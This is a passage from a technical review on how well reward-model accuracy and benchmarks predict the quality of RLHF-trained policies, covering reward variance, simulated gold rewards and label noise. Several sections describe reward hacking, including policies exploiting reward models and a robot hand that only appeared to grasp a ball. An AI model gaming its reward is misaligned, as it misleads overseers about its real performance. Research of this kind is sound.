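| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The experiments used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. There were two responses per prompt, so the policy learned from the difference between their rewards. Reward variance is half the average square of that difference.

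The gold reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate, low-variance reward model than with less accurate ones. The gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its highest correlation, 0.94, was with an average of variance and accuracy.

Variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained reward models in exactly the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The sixth model doesn't follow this order, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that including it helps explain the negative correlations. It is also artificial, since it gives almost no signal on half the prompts. The experiment confirms that perfect accuracy isn't enough for fast learning, but it doesn't show how often released reward models are accurate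 but teach slowly.

The link with gold reward was also weaker in their other experiments. With Pythia-1B as the policy, variance correlated at 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward but only 0.41 with the gain in gold reward. When they first fine-tuned Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback responses, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.26. Variance therefore predicts how fast the proxy reward rises better than it predicts how fast the policy improves.

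*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly by changing the spacing of the rewards. For each group of eight responses, the method raises the reward variance as far as possible without reversing any ranking or changing the probability-weighted average. The new rewards take at most three values: the highest allowed, the lowest allowed and one in between. With Pythia policies and two released reward models, the method reached a higher gold reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation, stretching the rewards uniformly would have left the advantages unchanged, so the benefit must have come from the new spacing.

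### When a proxy beats the gold reward

Razin and colleagues also trained policies directly on the gold reward. During the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. The gap was larger with the Pythia-1B policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, where the gold reward had a variance of 0.32 and the five trained proxies had variances between 0.69 and 0.76.

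Learning can be slow because the reward variance is low at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that the variance can also collapse during training. In its simulations, the best response has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre response 0.8 and every other response −1. Suppose the policy produces the mediocre response 10% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. Their advantages are 1.62 and 1.82, but in the simplest policy each response's update is its advantage times its probability, so the mediocre response's update is about 90 times as large. Once the mediocre response dominates, the rewards vary too little to teach the policy much. If its probability rose to 99.9% and the best response's stayed at 0.1%, the reward variance would fall from 0.29 to 0.00004.

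The follow-up proves that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. A proxy that scores the mediocre response too low avoids the delay, even though that low score would count as an error on a benchmark.

A similar effect appeared when Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO on prompts that placed two constraints on the answer, such as starting with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the starting policy, giving half credit for each could leave the policy satisfying only the easy one. Rewarding only answers that met both could teach both. But in some cases half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

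The researchers then tried to correct accuracy for such effects. Their adjusted measure does not penalize a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make that response more common. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

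### Released reward models

Razin and colleagues also compared four released reward models on six policies from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, with rewards on a common scale and accuracy measured on the policy's own responses.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Reward variance | Accuracy | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
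| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.453 | 76.3% | 0.418 | 0.272 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.397 | 73.6% | 0.415 | 0.248 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.472 | 75.6% | 0.554 | 0.248 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.552 | 67.4% | 0.870 | 0.243 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the largest gold gain for four of the six policies, although the differences for one of those four were within the noise. It came second to last for Pythia-1B, and last when the researchers repeated that run with GRPO. For Llama-3.2-1B after the same fine-tuning, RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly best despite its much lower RewardBench score.

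In these runs, RewardBench scores predicted how much a reward model overestimated the policy's gains better than they predicted the policy's quality, though four reward models are too few to establish a general rule. In the table, this overestimate, the gap between proxy and gold gains, grows from 0.15 for the highest-scoring reward model to 0.63 for the lowest. For all six policies, the two reward models that scored around 90 had smaller gaps than the two that scored 75 or less.

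RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and the largest proxy gain. Because it was inaccurate, little of that gain carried over to the gold reward.

### Slow reward models and exploitable ones

A slow reward model improves the policy too little within the training budget, which more training may fix. If the policy can exploit the reward model, more training makes matters worse. Razin and colleagues' theorems concern slow learning, but the researchers also say that less accurate reward models are usually more prone to reward hacking, and their experiments fit this view. During longer training on proxy rewards, the gold reward sometimes declined, and it levelled off sooner than during training on the gold reward itself. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's responses but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to cause hacking. Policies trained with accurate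 reward models also typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

Low variance can make a reward model look more robust than it is. The bound on training time holds for any reward function with values between −1 and 1, including the negative of the gold reward, so it also limits how fast the gold reward can fall. After a fixed number of steps, a policy trained with a low-variance reward model may show no hacking because it has barely changed. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence would reduce this problem.

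High variance could help at first but speed up exploitation later. Suppose the earlier exploit, which starts as one output in a thousand, outscores ordinary responses by only 3β, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. If the ordinary responses have similar scores, the exploit makes up about 2% of the optimal policy's outputs. Tripling every margin leaves accuracy unchanged but raises the exploit's share to about 89%.

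*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves that errors on rare outputs have little effect on training for a limited time. For the guarantee to cover longer training, the outputs must be exponentially rarer. A reward that speeds up learning could shorten the period the guarantee covers.

The experimental evidence that high reward variance creates a risk later in training is indirect. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with a larger Qwen model as the judge. The gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's true reward collapsed. A penalty on large gradients prevented the collapse. Gradients can be large only when reward variance is high, so the result is consistent with this risk. But Ackermann and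 colleagues didn't test different levels of reward variance, and their theory, which links steep peaks in the reward to inaccurate scores, assumes continuous actions instead of text.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists bounding and reshaping rewards among the defences against strong optimization, but states that reshaping alone fails if optimization is too aggressive. Reducing large reward margins this way could also slow early learning.

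RM-Gemma-2B had high variance and a large gap, but it was also the least accurate of the four, so its results can't show whether variance or low accuracy caused the gap. Yang and colleagues changed the spacing while preserving the ranking, but trained for only one pass over the prompts and left robustness to noise and distribution shift for future work. Extending their comparison until the gold reward peaks and declines would show whether the faster policy also starts exploiting the reward model sooner.

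## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Testing whether accuracy predicts the results of training requires many reward models, a policy optimized against each one, and a reliable measure of each policy's quality. Human judgement would be the natural measure, but Wen and colleagues needed about 35 million scores for the best-of-n half of their main experiment alone. They therefore followed Gao and colleagues in treating a reward model's scores as the true reward, and measured how well other reward models could replace it.

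A simulated gold reward also allows some measurements that human judges don't. The gold model always gives a response the same score, so annotator disagreement doesn't affect a proxy's measured accuracy. Researchers can also train a policy directly on the gold reward to see how much improvement was possible. However, the results apply to human preferences only if proxies err against the gold model in much the same way as real reward models err against people.

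### Ten reward models and ninety pairs

Wen and colleagues merged eight open preference datasets into about 112,000 pairs of responses and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected ones. They trained ten reward models on this data, all starting from the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward models differed only in the share of training labels that had been flipped at random. The flips overlapped, so the labels for a model with 15% flipped differed from those for a model with 10% flipped on only 5% of the pairs.

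Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. Accuracy was the share of RewardBench response pairs on which the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response, regardless of RewardBench's own labels. Wen and colleagues had 2,733 RewardBench prompts after removing duplicates, and they used the same prompts to test the optimized policies.

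The starting policy, also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was optimized by best-of-n with 1,280 candidates (a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats) and by PPO with no KL penalty.

### The normalised drop ratio

To compare results across gold models with different scales, Wen and colleagues defined the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = (gold reward of the proxy-trained policy − gold reward of the starting policy) / (gold reward of the gold-trained policy − gold reward of the starting policy)

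The two trained policies use the same settings. Suppose the starting policy has an average gold reward of 0, the gold-trained policy reaches 2.0 and the proxy-trained policy reaches 1.5. The ratio is then 0.75, because the proxy-trained policy gained three quarters as much as the gold-trained one. A ratio of 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio means optimization made the policy worse. The ratio can exceed 1, since training on a proxy sometimes improves a policy more than training on the gold reward does, as Razin and colleagues found.

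The name is misleading, because a high ratio means that the policy kept more of the gain. Wen and colleagues also call the ratio a measure of "regret", which normally means loss. Their formal definition of regret does increase as the policy gets worse, but computing it requires the best possible policy at a given KL divergence, which nobody can find. The ratio they used instead decreases as the policy gets worse. So when they report that accuracy is positively related to regret, they mean that policies trained with more accurate reward models were better.

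The ratio describes the policy at the end of optimization, so it measures final quality, not robustness. A ratio of 0.5 could come from a gold reward that is still rising, or from one that reached 0.9 of the available gain and then fell. The formula also doesn't include the proxy reward.

### How well accuracy predicted policy quality

| Relation between accuracy and the normalised drop ratio | Best-of-n | PPO |
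|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (ranks) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation (values) | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall correlation (order of pairs) | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the top choice | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The Kendall correlations mean that, ignoring ties, a developer who picked the more accurate of two proxies would have got the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% of the time with PPO.

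Mean reciprocal rank depends only on the most accurate of the nine proxies. That proxy scores 1 if its policy ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, and the scores are averaged over the gold models. Picking a proxy at random would give about 0.31. The PPO figure is close to 1/2, the score if the most accurate proxy always produced the second-best policy.

Accuracy was useful, but reward models with similar accuracy often trained policies of quite different quality. If two reward models swap roles as gold and proxy, the accuracy stays the same because it only measures how often they agree. The normalised drop ratios changed when the roles were swapped, so accuracy alone could not have determined them. PPO produced more extreme ratios than best-of-n.

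The correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent pairs, because the pairs reuse the same ten reward models and the policies optimized against them. One unusual PPO run therefore affects many pairs. In a separate test of KL penalties with the same reward models, the Spearman correlation at zero penalty was 0.484, compared with 0.610 before, while the Pearson correlation was slightly higher. The Spearman difference of 0.13, under nominally the same condition, is large compared with many of the effects that Wen and colleagues later studied.

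In that test, a penalty of 0.05 raised the Spearman correlation to 0.669, and a penalty of 0.1 gave 0.627. Wen and colleagues think that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable and therefore more predictable. But the mean reciprocal rank fell steadily, from 0.516 without a penalty to 0.375 at 0.1, so accuracy became worse at identifying the best reward model while becoming better at ranking the whole set. At a penalty of 0.5, training could collapse.

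### What changed the correlation

Many researchers expect a benchmark to predict training results better if its responses come from the policy that will be trained. Wen and colleagues tested this by replacing RewardBench's responses with samples from one language model at a time.

| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-n | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
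| Llama-3-8B, the policy's starting model | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

Responses from the policy's starting model gave the highest correlation for PPO and the lowest for best-of-n. Resampling the test responses shifted these correlations by about 0.03 to 0.05, so the improvement over the original responses for PPO is within the noise. The experiment sampled the policy only before optimization, so it doesn't show whether responses from later in training would have helped.

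The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive test sets paired a response from near the top with one from the middle. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimization, which pushes the policy further towards high-reward responses, so errors among those responses do more harm. This agrees with the theoretical argument that an error's effect depends on where in the ranking it falls. Most of RewardBench's chat pairs were not designed to test fine distinctions among good responses.

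The correlation also depended on the prompts. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the test prompts or replace them with new ones of the same category, and kept the policies' results fixed. Rewording had little effect on the correlation with best-of-n, but with PPO the Spearman correlation kept weakening as the share of rewritten prompts grew. Benchmark scores are therefore likely to be less predictive than the main results suggest when a developer trains with PPO on prompts unlike the benchmark's.

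Splitting RewardBench by subject gave a similar contrast. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with results on mathematics, while the correlations for accuracy in other categories were at most 0.343. With PPO, the correlation for accuracy on mathematics was 0.145, lower than that for accuracy on safety prompts. Unlike best-of-n, which treats every prompt separately, PPO changes parameters that all prompts share. Wen and colleagues suspect that training on one type of prompt influences the policy's behaviour on others, so accuracy in a category may be a poor predictor of PPO's results in that category.

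When Wen and colleagues compared five responses per prompt instead of two, the Spearman correlation rose slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Other ways of comparing the two rankings did slightly better, reaching 0.677 and 0.688. Calibration error, which measures how well the reward model's margins match its chance of being right, was a poor predictor (0.173 and 0.063).

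Extra responses also require more labeling. With the total number of responses fixed, using more responses per prompt and fewer prompts was usually better, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Wen and colleagues then simulated annotators who make mistakes on close pairs, and fixed the number of comparisons instead. Extra responses still helped with best-of-n, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant advantage with PPO. Larger test sets eventually stopped raising the correlation, so imprecise measurement of accuracy explains only part of the unpredictability.

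### Two gold models with different curves

Wen and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL divergence for best-of-n, which comes closer to measuring robustness than the normalised drop ratio. When the gold model had no flipped labels, its reward hardly fell under any of the proxies, even at high KL divergence. When the gold model had 15% of its labels flipped, its reward fell noticeably under nearly all of them, even though the two sets of gold-proxy pairs contained pairs with similar accuracy.

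The Gaussian model of independent noise predicts the first result and rules out the second. Wen and colleagues conclude that more complex forms of Goodhart's law were involved in the second case, and that accuracy alone may not reveal them.

The simulation itself may be another reason. Some proxies in the second case were trained on cleaner labels than the gold model was. The gold model's errors counted as the truth, so a proxy lost gold reward when it didn't share them. A person comparing the same responses might not have seen a decline. The two curves show that similar accuracy can accompany different degrees of overoptimization, but not how often people would see the same difference.

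### The accuracy paradox

A smaller study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), reported that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones.

Chen and colleagues used T5-small, T5-base and T5-large as policies, language models with roughly 60 million to 770 million parameters. The policies wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions from the QA-Feedback dataset, with the help of supplied passages. Separate reward models judged the answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for different numbers of steps.

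| Quality judged | Training steps | Accuracy of the proxies | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

Training used PPO with a KL penalty, and a run stopped if its KL divergence passed 20. At regular intervals, a separate reward model scored the policy on each quality. For all three qualities and all three policy sizes, the policies trained on proxy reward models of intermediate accuracy scored highest.

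The accuracy in this study differs from benchmark accuracy. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) introduced the dataset and describes the underlying method. The relevance model classifies whether each part of a sentence contains an error, and the factuality model does the same for whole sentences. Their accuracy is the share of these parts or sentences they classify correctly. Only the completeness model learns from comparisons between whole answers.

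The evaluators, which Chen and colleagues call highly accurate, were at most 1 percentage point more accurate than the best proxies. They have the same names as the three reward models from the 2023 paper, which had the same architecture and training dataset as the proxies, so evaluators and proxies probably share many errors. Shared errors should have favoured the most accurate proxies, whose scores would have been closest to the evaluators', so they are unlikely to have caused the paradox. The evaluators also have some support from human judgement, because annotators' comparisons of the trained policies in the 2023 paper largely agreed with the evaluators' scores.

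A more serious concern is that the result could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues list a single random seed, plot their results as surfaces without error bars, and pick the highest points. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would fail to produce the best policy 90% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, too, the most accurate proxy often didn't produce the best policy, yet accuracy and policy quality were positively related overall, so a peak at intermediate accuracy doesn't rule out such a relation.

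Chen and colleagues explain the result by saying that moderately accurate reward models keep training balanced and prevent overfitting, but their measurements don't follow one pattern. The best-performing reward model gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one for relevance, higher but less varied rewards for factuality, and lower but more varied rewards for completeness. Razin and colleagues' theory would predict more variance in all three, but it concerns variance within a single prompt, which these figures may not measure. Accuracy also varied with training time, so the less accurate reward models may have differed in other ways, such as the confidence of their scores.

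Chen and colleagues note that they used one dataset, small policies and one reward model architecture, so their result is best treated as an early sign that the most accurate reward model does not necessarily produce the best policy. Later theoretical work on reward variance gives stronger support for that claim. Neither the experiments nor the theory supports choosing a reward model because it is less accurate.

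### Random label errors and learned biases

A different weakness in Wen and colleagues' design is that flipping labels at random probably produces errors closer to noise than to the biases a policy can exploit. If so, their correlations may make accuracy look like a better predictor than it is for real reward models. This is an inference from how they made the labels, since they did not compare random flips with biased ones.

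The arithmetic of flipping supports it. Suppose annotators prefer A to B with probability P, and someone flips a share α of the labels at random. The probability that a label favours A becomes

P′ = α + (1 − 2α)P

If A leads by 3 points under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability P that A is preferred is 95%. With 20% of labels flipped at random, P′ is 77%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.2. With unlimited data, the flips would shrink A's lead but leave the ranking intact, as long as the flipped fraction α is below one half. With limited data, they also cause ranking errors, but they don't favour one kind of response over another.

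If the same number of labels were wrong, but only in pairs where the worse response is longer, the reward model would learn to reward length, which a policy can add to any answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random error in human annotators' labels, while errors that consistently point in one direction become part of the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links biases in preference models to patterns in the data used to train popular reward models. Wen and colleagues probably weakened one of the most familiar of these patterns by balancing the lengths of their training responses.

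The type of error a verifier makes can strongly affect training. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) added errors to a verifier for arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. When the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, performance stalled with one word and collapsed to near zero with another, and the initial error rate didn't predict which would happen. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate, although random errors can still lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

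These experiments corrupted the reward directly, whereas Wen and colleagues corrupted the labels from which a reward model learned. Training might turn random label errors into consistent errors on some types of response. The fall in gold reward under the 15% model suggests that the errors in their experiment were not pure noise. Structured label errors aren't always more harmful than random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots from preference labels, using a method designed to filter out random errors. Some structured errors did more damage than random ones, but in a walking task, errors linked to the force of the robot's movements did less.

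*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides more direct evidence that real reward models have exploitable errors that accuracy doesn't reflect. It describes retraining a reward model on examples of the exploits that a policy had found. The new model had about the same average accuracy as the old one. A policy trained against the new model still improved at first on the MindEval benchmark and then declined while its reward kept rising, mostly through different exploits.

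Flipping different shares of labels also spreads the reward models over a range of accuracy, which makes a correlation easier to find. Using best-of-n only, Wen and colleagues tried two other ways of varying the reward models: training models of different sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on the same data, and training models on growing portions of the dataset. The correlation was much lower when they varied the amount of data, possibly because the reward models were too similar in accuracy. Developers choosing among the top entries on a leaderboard face the same difficulty, since those entries also have similar accuracy.

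### Errors that the gold model shares

Wen and colleagues trained all ten of their reward models from the same starting model and on the same prompts and responses. If all ten overrated confident-sounding answers, for instance, a policy that learned to sound confident would gain both gold and proxy reward, and the experiment would record an improvement. Gao and colleagues raised the same concern about their own setup, because reward models' scores tend to be correlated.

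Using a gold model from another family would reduce this problem, but even a stronger gold model can be exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with reasoning judges in which the policy's outputs exploited the gold judge too.

Gao and colleagues identify a second gap, between the labels people give and what they want, that no simulated gold reward captures. They cite a robotic hand trained from human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people watching it approved, so a gold model that perfectly reproduced their judgements would have rewarded it too.

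## Correlations across released reward models

Wen and colleagues could compare 90 pairs of reward models because they simulated the gold reward. The main training experiments with real reward models are much smaller, with 4 to 17 reward models each. Benchmark scores predict best-of-n selection well and separate very poor reward models from usable ones, but they only weakly predict which usable model will train the best policy.

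### Better reward models, similar policies

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early sign of this in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They built four reward models from TÜLU 2, an open language model, using two model sizes and two training sets. One training set was UltraFeedback, and the other was a larger mixture that added human ratings, web forum votes and mathematics. They then trained the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 with PPO against each reward model and tested the policies on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

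| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | PPO average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0 | 25.7 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 | 26.7 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 31.6 |

The starting policy averaged 56.8, so training helped in every case. But reward models whose RewardBench scores differed by almost 19 points produced policies whose averages differed by only 1.2, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Some of that 1.2-point spread is probably noise, since Ivison and colleagues report averages of both 62.2 and 61.7 for what they describe as the same setup with the first reward model.

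The reward models differed in their ability to judge responses. Their averages differed by 4.2 points in the best-of-16 test, which used only the benchmarks that require long answers, but most of that difference disappeared in training.

The averages also hide some large differences between policies. The two 70B reward models had almost the same RewardBench score, but the policy trained with one scored 6.5 points higher on GSM8K's mathematics problems, while the policy trained with the other scored 4.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended answers. A developer who cared about mathematics could not have told from the overall RewardBench score which reward model to prefer.

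The training prompts also mattered. When Ivison and colleagues trained on prompts from the GSM8K training set, the best policy's GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62%, and both 70B reward models brought large gains. The 13B UltraFeedback reward model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general set slightly lowered the overall average with all four reward models.

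### Human votes on nine policies

Frick and colleagues checked PPE against human opinion of the trained policies. They took nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, reasoning that these would be the hardest to tell apart. For each of 8,000 prompts, they sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had every reward model score them. Each reward model's highest-scored response became the chosen response, and one at a randomly drawn position in its ranking became the rejected one.

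They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization). DPO makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one and, unlike PPO, doesn't sample new responses during training. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days.

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Arena score of its policy |
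|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 1189 |
| *Starting policy, no DPO* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 1172 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting policy, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes. Four policies scored below the starting policy, but within the margin of error of about 10 points.

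Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores best of all the measures in PPE, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers was less predictive, and mathematics was the most predictive subject among them. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots predicted the scores poorly. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked 20 chatbots in almost the same order as human voters, with a rank correlation of 0.95. But it picked the preferred response in only 57% of individual comparisons, and the policy trained with it was no better than the starting one.

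Frick and colleagues also combined each reward model's scores across prompt categories, such as coding and mathematics. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. This is plausible, but nine reward models are too few to distinguish 0.80 from 0.77. With nine data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95.

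The overall figures in the table have a correlation of 0.71, which drops to 0.28 without the two Athene reward models. Several of PPE's researchers also worked on Athene.

The experiment favoured accuracy in other ways. The benchmark's votes, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. Developers can seldom match a benchmark to their own use that closely, and Wen and colleagues found that changing the benchmark's prompts weakened its correlation with PPO results. The reward model influenced training only through its ranking of the 16 responses, so low reward variance, which can slow PPO, could do no harm.

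RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues conclude that RewardBench no longer predicts results for top reward models. But they had chosen reward models with high RewardBench scores, which removed much of the variation that could have produced a positive correlation.

### RewardBench 2 in selection and in training

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 with both best-of-n sampling and PPO. Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model fine-tuned on example answers but not yet on preferences.

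For best-of-n, 113 reward models each chose from the same 16 candidate responses per prompt. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, general reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. If the reward models were independent, the confidence interval would be about 0.82 to 0.91. Scores in the Factuality domain were the most predictive, and mathematics scores were especially predictive of results in mathematics and coding.

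The correlation of 0.87 was measured with a policy whose answers vary widely in quality, and that choice helped raise it. Malik and colleagues also tried generating candidates with more capable models, but too many of the 16 answers were correct, so the reward models had little to choose between.

For PPO, they trained the same policy against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks, using the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. The starting policy scored 54.1, and the equivalent Tulu model trained with DPO scored 60.3.

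| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

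The three reward models trained on deliberately reversed labels behaved as expected. The worst scored 6.1, well below the 25 expected from guessing, and its policy lost 16 points. Above a benchmark score of about 50, PPO results levelled off, roughly matching the DPO model.

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, but they were among the worst with PPO. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy coming from different post-trained models. Those models, Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, are closely related because they share a base model.

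The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data did somewhat better, but still fell short of the main group. Their training prompts differed from those used in PPO, and their shortfall fits what Ivison and colleagues saw when they moved a weak reward model to unfamiliar prompts. Across the five mismatched reward models, a higher benchmark score always went with a worse policy.

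In the best-of-16 tests, the Llama-based reward models were better than the others at scoring responses from the policy that PPO started from, so the problem must have arisen during training. The policy may have moved towards responses that these reward models score inaccurately, their scores may have varied too little for the policy to learn much from them, or the scale of their scores may have been a poor match for the KL penalty. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty and the gap remained, which is some evidence against the last explanation.

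They also found that, across 977 prompts, reward models based on Llama, Tulu and Qwen each ranked responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did. A Llama-based reward model might therefore make a Tulu policy's responses more like Llama's, although nobody has shown that this causes the poor PPO results.

Three reward models built on one language model and tested with one policy are too little evidence to treat lineage as a general rule. InternLM2-7B comes from a different model family than Llama, yet the policy trained with it ranked third in Frick and colleagues' experiment. But that experiment used DPO, so the policy never produced new responses during training for the reward model to misjudge.

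Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They also show that other benchmarks have the same limitation.

### Restricted range

The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results depends heavily on which reward models one includes. Malik and colleagues' published scores give these figures:

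| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | −0.26 |
| Same, plus the three with reversed labels | 12 | 0.88 |
| All | 17 | 0.72 |
| All except the lowest-scoring one | 16 | 0.21 |

Including one reward model, which scored 6.1, raises the overall correlation from 0.21 to 0.72. This is an extreme case of a statistical problem called restriction of range. Height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less well among professional players, who are nearly all tall. Similarly, a benchmark score can be informative across all reward models but nearly useless for choosing among the best.

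If the relationship follows a straight line with even scatter, the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let r be the correlation across all reward models. Suppose a developer considers only a group whose benchmark scores have u times the original standard deviation. The correlation within that group is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r = 0.87, as in the best-of-16 test, and u = 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.40. It falls because the remaining reward models differ less, so other influences account for a larger share of the variation in results, even though the benchmark is as accurate as before.

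Restriction of range can't fully explain the PPO results, though. It weakens a correlation but doesn't change the slope of the underlying line. The best-fitting line through the 12 Tulu-based reward models with matching prompts rises by 0.3 PPO points for each benchmark point. It predicts an improvement of 5.5 PPO points between benchmark scores of 49.8 and 68.5, or 2.5 when fitted without the lowest-scoring reward model. But the nine reward models in that range produced policies within 1.2 points of each other, with no upward trend. The levelling off therefore looks real, at least for this policy and these tasks.

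The slightly negative correlation among the nine reward models is no reason to prefer lower scores, because with nine data points the 95% confidence interval for −0.26 runs from −0.79 to 0.49. Two of the nine had the same base model, data and training settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, so differences of this size can arise from chance alone. Malik and colleagues also list the nine models' scores on the first RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of PPE. These scores predict the PPO results no better, with correlations from −0.44 to 0.12.

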